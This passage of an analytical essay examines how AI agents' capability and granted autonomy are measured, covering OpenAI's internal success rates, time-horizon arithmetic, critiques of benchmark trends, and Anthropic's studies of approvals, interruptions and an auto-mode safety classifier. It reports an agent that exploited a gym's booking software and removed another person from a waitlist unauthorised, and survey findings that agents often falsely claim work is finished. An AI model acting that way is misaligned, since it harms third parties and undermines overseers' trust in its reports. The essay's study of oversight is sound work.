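METR's tasks are self-contained, with a fixed goal and an automatic score, but Lee points out that much real work depends on other jobs, colleagues or the outside world. Sometimes nobody is sure which task needs doing, the goal changes during the project, or people disagree about whether the result is good.

An engineer who has maintained a system for years knows which parts tend to break and whom to ask about them, while an agent has only the information it can read. The engineer's knowledge also shortens the task. A bug might take a freelancer five hours to fix and the system's maintainer thirty minutes. An agent that fixes half of all such bugs would then have a 50% horizon of five hours measured by the freelancer's time, or thirty minutes measured by the maintainer's. This gap is within the range METR found when it timed both kinds of worker on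 its own software.

A clean comparison would run the same model on test tasks and company tasks, measure both by how long they take the same kind of worker, and apply the same standard of success. OpenAI's figures only partly meet these conditions, but they cover real requests over many months, and OpenAI has described how it produced them.

### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI published its first account on 6 September 2026 and a second on 18 November. Both concern coding agents such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the people in its research organisation who use them, including staff who build infrastructure or manage projects.

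For the September account, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort the sessions in which researchers gave agents work. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. It then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would have taken, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. The charts omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

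Success rates generally rose between January and July, but these figures count a task as a success even if a person helped. Over the last six months of the data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, since a researcher may step in to save time or because the goal has changed. The share is therefore an upper limit on how many successes depended on help. Even so, most successes on the longest tasks came from a person and an agent working together, which the 2012 debate between tools and agents hardly considered.

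OpenAI announced in the same account that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The words "under human direction" matter here because people often intervened even in half-day tasks.

### What agents finished alone

In November OpenAI reported that the rate at which agents succeeded without any intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the new rates do not directly continue the September series.

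The average hides large differences between kinds of work. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of unaided success since the start of August. Several come from press coverage of the November account, in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

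| Kind of work | Success without a person |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The lowest rate is for writing code that serves models, even though METR measured its long horizons on programming tasks. This code has to fit into a large existing system and run efficiently at scale, so it probably requires much of the context that test tasks leave out. Part of the spread may also come from task length, which the table does not hold constant.

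Monitoring a training run mostly means watching a long computation and noticing trouble, so an agent can do it all night without solving anything difficult.

Researchers also described weaknesses that a success rate may miss. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgment, software quality and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's staff complained of "AI slop", output they had to review closely before using it at larger scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). These weaknesses resemble METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgment.

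OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its newest models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers said people had come up with all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra was released on the day of the November account. Researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

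### More agents and more spending

Researchers used agents far more over the same months. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent-workday. Between them, Infobae and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* report half an agent-workday per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October. The October figure is about 46 hours a day, or almost two agents running day and night for every researcher. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

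In September OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), this indicates how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The later figure of 5.7 is also on a different basis, because it is per calendar day and includes days when nobody is at work.

The dollar value of this use rose just as steeply. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which are not what OpenAI itself paid, the median researcher's use came to more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it came to more than $7,000, then $11,000 and $23,000. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that the rise could reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

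OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

These are large numbers for systems that fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone. The questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the product. But the answers make some sense, because someone running several agents can discard a bad result and lose little time, as long as spotting it takes much less time than doing the work. Agents also save time on small things. OpenAI found that researchers posted fewer questions in one of its main internal support channels, and one team stopped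 holding help sessions.

### Two horizons from the same figures

METR's logistic formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into time horizons. This illustrative calculation, which is not OpenAI's, assumes that tasks in the two-to-four-hour group take three hours and those in the four-to-eight-hour group take six.

In March the odds of success were 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, on three-hour tasks and 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15, on six-hour tasks. The natural logarithms of these odds are −1.21 and −1.90, so doubling the task length lowers the log odds by 0.69. A 50% chance of success means log odds of zero. Reaching that from three hours takes 1.21/0.69, or 1.74, halvings, which gives 54 minutes. An 80% chance means log odds of 1.39, which takes two more halvings and gives about 13 minutes.

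In October the log odds of success were −0.16 at three hours and −0.62 at six, a drop of 0.46 per doubling. The 50% horizon comes to 141 minutes. Reaching 80% now takes three halvings of task length instead of two, so the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | | |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | | |
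| 50% horizon | 54 min | 141 min | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 17 min | 1.3 times | 19 months |

In these results, the 50% horizon for real work grew nearly as fast as METR's latest estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, and faster than the seven months in its original paper. The 80% horizon, a measure of more reliable performance, hardly grew in most of a year. The two horizons grew at different rates because the odds of success grew 3.6 times on six-hour tasks but only 2.9 times on three-hour tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. On a flatter curve, success stays near 50% over a wide range of lengths and reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks.

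Which time horizon matters depends on what happens when the agent fails. A researcher who checks every result and can quickly recognize a good one gets a lot from a system that is right half the time. Someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it needs a success rate of at least 80%. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't measure reliability. He added that a model whose 50% horizon is too long for the task suite to measure still has plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%.

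The 80% figure is poorly supported, however. OpenAI's two groups begin at two hours, so the calculation has to extend the curve far below the data to reach 17 minutes. A small change in the rate for either group can therefore change the result a lot. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes. At 37% it would be 10 minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would stay between 133 and 147 minutes at either rate.

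A straight line may also fit short tasks poorly. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, difficulty for an AI hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. If the same holds for OpenAI's tasks, the 80% horizon could appear stuck, then cross most of that range after a slight improvement. The assumption about midpoints matters much less. Using the groups' geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, would lower every horizon by about 6% and leave the growth rates unchanged.

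### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The best-known criticism of METR's trend based on this kind of data is Ramez Naam's essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which appeared on the day METR published its November update. Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AIs can do in real work and that the exaggeration is growing. He attributes it largely to automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut problems even within computer science.

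Naam uses the 80% horizon, which had reached about four hours on METR's chart with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. He estimates the horizons of newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

Naam then compares these benchmark estimates with figures from inside the companies. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart similar to OpenAI's, showing how often AIs succeeded on tasks of different lengths within the company, but for only one period. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after raising the number to account for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for faults in agents' tools. The benchmark estimates are 33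 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which puts them at almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's.

Naam finds an even larger gap in his comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, AIs can by about now complete software tasks that take people months, a task length that Naam estimates is more than 100 times too long. He credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ widely.

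Naam anticipates the objection that a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings, which exponential growth would soon cover. He answers that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart in a dispute with a critic who had cited METR's horizons and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI was close.

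### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap may arise because the task lengths are based on people who work at different speeds. Naam notes that METR thought an expert might do its tasks up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. If OpenAI and Google based their estimates on such experts, removing a factor of ten leaves a gap of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google. Naam is right that this does not close the gap, but it would account for most of it on a logarithmic scale. If the companies instead based their estimates on ordinary skilled programmers, the whole gap remains.

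The benchmark estimate is also less reliable than METR's published horizons. METR had not measured the newest models, and Naam's figures for them assume that a five-point rise in the index still doubles the horizon. The 80% horizon at OpenAI lies well outside the two groups used above, so the ratio of 33 can easily combine errors in both estimates. The direction of the gap is hard to doubt, though, because agents with an 80% horizon of nine hours on OpenAI's tasks would not fail at 65% of those taking four to eight hours.

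Changes in the tasks people assign can also distort the growth rate. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures do not isolate the models' abilities. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of routine half-hour tasks and 30% of hard ones, and four in five of its tasks are routine. Its overall success rate is 78%. A better model succeeds at 95% and 45%, but by then half its tasks are hard, so its overall rate falls to 70%. The horizon would appear to shrink even though the agent had improved at both kinds of task.

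The mix of tasks can also change in the opposite direction. In September OpenAI reported notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs. These two activities have the highest success rates in November's table, so a shift towards them would raise the average without any gain in ability. Infobae reports that OpenAI thought a change in delegated tasks might explain part of the improvement. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to run its March and October models on the same sample of real requests.

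Scoring errors affect the 50% and 80% horizons differently. If the classifier mislabeled one in ten successes and one in ten failures, a true success rate of 50% would still measure as 50%, but a true rate of 87.5% would measure as 80%. The measured 80% horizon would then be the task length at which agents succeed 87.5% of the time, which is shorter than the true 80% horizon. Random errors in estimating task length also lower the measured 80% horizon, because they put some short tasks in the long groups and some long tasks in the short groups, which flattens the curve. Both kinds of error would make Naam's gap look too large. Work that seems finished but contains hidden mistakes would have the opposite effect, because the classifier might count it as a success.

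Naam's adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools covers some of these problems, and he says his conclusions hold under different choices. His case is stronger on the horizon's length than on its growth. The 80% horizon he tracks is the most sensitive to scoring errors and to changes in what people delegate, while the 50% horizon, calculated from the same four OpenAI success rates, more than doubled in seven months.

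Evidence from Anthropic weighs against Naam's conclusion that AI progress is much slower than the charts imply. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company from inside and estimated that its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, could be less than a year away.

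Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. He also objects that outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence.

METR's finding and OpenAI's low success rates can both be right. An unaided success rate counts a job as a failure if the agent did 90% of it and a researcher corrected the rest, even if the agent saved the researcher most of a day.

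## How to measure the autonomy people grant

A time horizon measures what an AI can do when nobody steps in. The autonomy an AI is granted depends on its users, so researchers study records of ordinary use to see how long an agent runs between messages, which actions people approve, and when they stop it. The fullest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

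One source was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. The other was its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own products on Claude models. The API covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could see only separate tool calls there, such as running a command or sending an email, and could not reliably join them into sessions. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude did most of the sorting and scoring.

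### Time between human inputs

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

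The 99.9th percentile turn length then fell to about 42 minutes. The number of people using Claude Code had doubled between January and mid-February, and this alone could lower the figure. Suppose newcomers make as many turns as established users, but no very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns is then the longest 0.2% of established users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile falls to what used to be their 99.8th, even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic also suggests that people moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

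Turn length can fall while autonomy stays the same or rises. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which could cut a 50-minute turn to as little as 20 minutes without reducing the agent's autonomy. Parallel sub-agents also shorten turns, because four copies sharing an hour's work may finish in little more than 15 minutes. This matters more as the use of sub-agents spreads. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

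A long turn can also exaggerate autonomy, since the agent may be stuck or waiting for a slow program. Anthropic does not list permission prompts among the events that end a turn, so a long turn may include several approvals. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a turn runs from one human input to the next, so the two definitions could give different turn lengths for the same work.

Counting the actions an AI takes per prompt, unlike timing them, doesn't depend on how fast it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October to April and found that each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Sessions by novices at the task averaged about five actions per prompt, and sessions by experts twelve. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month,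 the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added only 9%. Over four steps that compounds to 41%, far less than the raw difference of 140%, so much of that difference comes from what experts work on and which models they use. The count also treats all actions alike, so ten file reads score higher than one command that deletes a database.

### Approvals

Claude Code's default settings used to require approval for every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained in March. Users could turn these prompts off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as growing trust, but added that some people were changing a cautious default to suit their preferences.

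Selection may also explain part of the rise. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing from the start to let it run on its own.

The use of automatic approval is also a poor measure of how closely the remaining users supervise. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared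 early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. Still, the decline within sessions fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. A session in which someone clicked "approve" 200 times may have had little more oversight than one with the prompts switched off.

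*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September, points the same way. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Chance could easily explain the difference. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code, so code review can miss it.

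Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Any chart of automatic approval will jump in August without users having decided to trust the agent more. Automatic approval also no longer means that an action went unchecked.

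### Interruptions and questions

People can also supervise by watching the agent and stopping it. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. It concluded that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the increase occurs because a user who sees a prompt before each action can refuse there and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledged that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

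An interruption isn't always a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone. Most corrections also come after the turn ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted roughly one turn in twenty but pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model identified the pushback, and it agreed with people on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. The 46% is therefore approximate, but labelling errors can't explain the whole gap between the two rates.

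Anthropic's account of experienced users is reassuring because more interruptions would make up for fewer approvals. Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of developers and did not find it. Developers who granted more autonomy reported approving actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. The survey relies on developers' memory of their habits and did not compare interruption rates, so both findings can be true.

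An agent can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Claude offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it needed a password or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. An agent without a password has to stop however much freedom it has. Anthropic warned that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before starting, may affect how often it asks. Fewer questions over time could mean that an agent understands its users better or that it guesses more.

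### Human presence in tool calls

Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each of 998,481 randomly chosen API tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds.

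The 73% is an upper bound. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message may appear in the record only because the agent is analysing it. However, a customer's staff may review the results later, and Anthropic cannot see those reviews.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long jobs. If nine supervised agents make ten calls each and one unsupervised agent makes 90, people are involved in half the calls but nine-tenths of the jobs. The figure does not describe the economy as a whole either, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and no other field for more than a few percent.

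### Later and independent figures

The table compares Anthropic's February results with those of Baumann and colleagues for Claude Code sessions between January and September 2026.

| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45, then about 42 | 55 minutes |
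| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent wrote |
| Agent's questions | more frequent than interruptions | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less frequent than interruptions |

In both datasets, the typical turn is very short and a small number last most of an hour. The datasets differ on clarifying questions, perhaps because of definitions. Anthropic classified why Claude ended its turns, while Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to a dedicated question tool. The developers Baumann and colleagues studied are also unusual, because they are early adopters working in public, and 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging software. Their data also exclude sessions whose output the developer abandoned.

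Little changed over the nine months, even though METR's highest published 50% horizon rose from about five hours to at least 16. The median turn length stayed about the same, the longest turns fluctuated, and the rates of interruptions, questions and pushback were fairly stable. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code did rise, from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in the others, so they were still overseeing the agent when it wrote nearly all the code.

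Figures from other companies measure different things. OpenAI's count of human interventions in successful long tasks covers only its own research staff. Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in agent, examined hundreds of millions of interactions from July to October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks*, 55% of the tasks people gave the agent were personal and 30% professional, mostly mundane jobs such as editing documents and searching for products. Usage data like these cannot show which tasks people chose not to give the agent, or why.

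Logs also don't show whether a user granted an agent its autonomy or the agent took it. A newspaper report describes an Australian man who asked an agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software and removed someone ahead of him. A log would record a long run without human input, though he had never authorised those methods.

None of these measures works well for people who run many agents. One developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. Each session produces ordinary turns but gets only part of his attention. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a single scale of trust in one agent cannot describe this kind of work. Anthropic's June study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs rather than people start the agent. The company calls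 such use a substantial share of activity, and it probably includes much of the most autonomous use.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic inferred a "deployment overhang" from its February data, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella make similar arguments. If an overhang exists, autonomy could rise quickly without better models, as people let existing models use more of the autonomy they can already handle.

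Anthropic cautioned that task horizons and turn lengths are not directly comparable, because a horizon measures difficulty, not running time. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly five hours and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted 42 minutes, which is the most obvious evidence that people grant models less autonomy than they can handle. However, an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in roughly 42 minutes, so the longest turns could already be at the horizon. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. The median turn of 45 seconds is also weak evidence, because many requests are small and need no more time than that.

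Anthropic's second piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. The company argued that if only the models' ability mattered, turn length should have jumped with each launch. The smooth rise is good evidence that something besides new models contributed, such as daily improvements to the product or experienced users giving the agent more ambitious tasks.

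A gradual rise in turn length does not show that the older models had unused capacity. People may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in ability could lead to a gradual rise in turn length. Anthropic's chart also averages over seven days, which smooths out any jump. Most importantly, a longer turn is not necessarily a successful one. To show spare capacity, Anthropic would have to follow the same users with the same model and find that they gave it longer tasks without more failures.

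Anthropic's internal figures are more informative because they include task success. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models changed during those months, and better models would produce both trends without any overhang. The two measures may also not be independent, because Claude judged success from the session records, and a session with many corrections probably looks less successful.

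Later data also show success rising while people intervene less. *When AI builds itself* reports Claude's success rates for four grades of difficulty. According to the summary in *RSI Is the New AGI*, success on open-ended problems rose from less than 20% to 76% between September 2025 and May 2026, and success on substantial ones rose from under 40% to over 80%. The software vendor Gaugr adds in its own summary that Anthropic's staff had needed to correct or take over from Claude less and less often for a year. Gains that large suggest that staff intervened less mainly because Claude had improved, and they make it hard to infer what the 2025 models could have done with more freedom.

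### Checking as a reason to hold back

The rival explanation is that people withhold autonomy because they need to check the work, and would keep doing so with a better model. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide for engineers, Yoon (2026) argues that the right level of autonomy depends on the task, not the model, and considers how easy it is to check the work and undo mistakes. An agent can run alone on code that tests will verify and a programmer can easily reverse, but it should only assist where errors are hard to spot and permanent.

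When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible, so reliability alone was not enough. In the same survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

People at Anthropic also review some kinds of work more closely than others. In notes published in July, the programmer Simon Willison reported that an agent lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes, while people still review critical changes by hand. The developer who runs several sessions at once goes back to reviewing each item when Claude comments on other teams' code.

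Users grant agents wide autonomy in carrying out a plan but much less in choosing one. They refused only 3% of requests to perform an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the step at which an agent leaves planning and begins work accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Anthropic's June study estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Longer horizons do not necessarily change this division, because an agent that can execute a plan perfectly may still have the wrong plan.

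Checking may also be worth the effort. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the person and the agent both wrote code had a median cost of $0.92 per 100 committed lines, against $2.71 where the agent wrote nearly everything. Commits from the agent-written sessions also introduced security flaws at 3.2 times the rate per line of the shared ones. This wasn't an experiment, and people may hand over different kinds of projects, so the comparison cannot establish that human involvement caused the difference.

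The rival reading also has a problem, because much of the checking people still do is poor. If testers miss 86% of dangerous commands, withholding autonomy by approving each action sometimes adds little safety, and removing those prompts could be a real gain. This supports a limited version of the overhang that covers approvals of single actions, not whole tasks.

The survey results do not fully support Yoon either. Across 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Activities should matter more if the task decided everything, but a category like "testing" covers both a trivial check and one that protects a payment system, and most of the variation remained unexplained. The survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes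 coding agents that adapt to how closely a developer wants to supervise them, found that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others.

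## How to compare short assistance with handing over whole tasks

People mostly use agents in short stretches, with a median turn of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, and they keep most decisions about the plan for themselves. If short, checked assistance provides most of AI's value, they lose little by working this way, buyers have little reason to move from tools to agents, and the competition claim is much weaker. Otherwise, people who check every step will fall behind those who hand over whole jobs.

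### How much work comes in long tasks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated in October how human working time divides between short and long tasks, to find out how much AI research a longer time horizon would automate. He counted hours instead of tasks, because one eight-hour task takes as much of a person's time as sixteen half-hour ones.

He used three collections of tasks. The first is the 96 longer tasks in METR's current suite that METR has timed people on. The second is 246 issues that 16 experienced developers worked on in their own open-source projects for a METR study in early 2025. The third is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote these tasks from their own work and estimated how long each takes (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*).

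| Collection | Median task | Longest task | Hours in tasks over 4 h | Hours in tasks over 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 0.4 h | 18.5 h | 74% | 37% |
| Open-source issues | 1.2 h | 10 h | 32% | 10% |
| GDPval | 4 h | 605 h | not published | at least 59% (8 h or longer) |

Only 15 of the 96 METR tasks take more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the hours. An AI that could do every task of up to four hours and nothing longer would cover 26% of the work in METR's collection and 68% in the developers' collection.

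Neither set of tasks is a fair sample of anyone's job. METR chose its tasks to test AIs at many lengths, so the share of long ones reflects its design. In the other study, METR asked the developers to pick issues that would take at most two hours, or to split longer ones, which removed much of the longer work. Even so, many issues ran over. The developers' forecasts put only 9% of the hours in issues longer than four hours, but the actual share was 32%. Someone deciding in advance how to use an AI may therefore not know that a job will be long.

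Patwardhan and colleagues published only averages, quartiles and extremes for GDPval, so the 59% in the table is a lower bound calculated from those figures. A quarter of the tasks take up to two hours, half up to four, and three quarters up to eight. If every task in the three shorter quarters took the maximum time for its quarter, those tasks would contribute 3.5 hours to the average task length. The average is 8.6 hours, so the longest quarter must contribute at least 5.1 hours, or 59%.

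GDPval's dollar values are just as concentrated. The median task is worth $147 and the average $391, and by the same reasoning, at least 63% of the total value is in the most valuable quarter of tasks. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each value by multiplying the task's length by the median hourly wage in that occupation. This method makes longer tasks worth more, so the figures cannot show whether an hour of a long task is worth more than an hour of a short one.

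Prices for single tasks vary far more than their lengths suggest. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, collected 100 office jobs and priced each one, using practitioners' own prices where available and experts' estimates elsewhere. The average job took 2.3 hours and was worth $6.86, or about $3 an hour. GDPval's average is about $45 an hour. Much of the difference reflects who does the work, since GDPval covers American professionals while Zhou and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Baidu, chose jobs a junior assistant might do. The best model they tested scored 17.9, against 27.8 for people, though all the models were faster and cheaper.

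The distribution of task lengths matters only if people cannot split long tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so a ten-hour job remains entirely human work until the horizon reaches ten hours. On his main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people could cut every job into half-hour pieces without extra effort, an AI with a half-hour horizon could help with all of it.

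### Why short horizons did not automate short jobs

In May 2025 the best AIs completed about half of METR's hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them themselves. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) argues that people's failure to use the tools only partly explains this.

His most important explanation was that a horizon measured on software tasks says little about other work. If researchers had chosen chess instead, he noted, citing his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, the same method would have given early-1990s computers horizons of hours or days. Simple computer chores, by contrast, would have given short horizons. On OSWorld, a test of such chores, people succeeded 73% of the time and typically needed under two minutes, while the best AI succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

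Reliability was another explanation. By Ho's rough extrapolation, the best model's horizon of about an hour would shrink to less than a minute if it had to succeed 99% of the time. Ho also considered how often people fail. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, but many lacked the expertise or gave up early, partly because METR's pay scheme rewarded them for moving on to easier tasks. An employee doing familiar work has less reason to fail in these ways.

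Ho's last explanation was that AI lacks context. He looked at emails he had received, including a question about a possible job, a request for feedback and a follow-up to an earlier conversation. An AI could have written a fluent reply to any of them, but it would have had no information about what Ho and the sender had already said to each other or what Ho wanted. To automate such replies fully, people might have to record their conversations routinely, which raises problems of privacy and manners that a better model would not solve.

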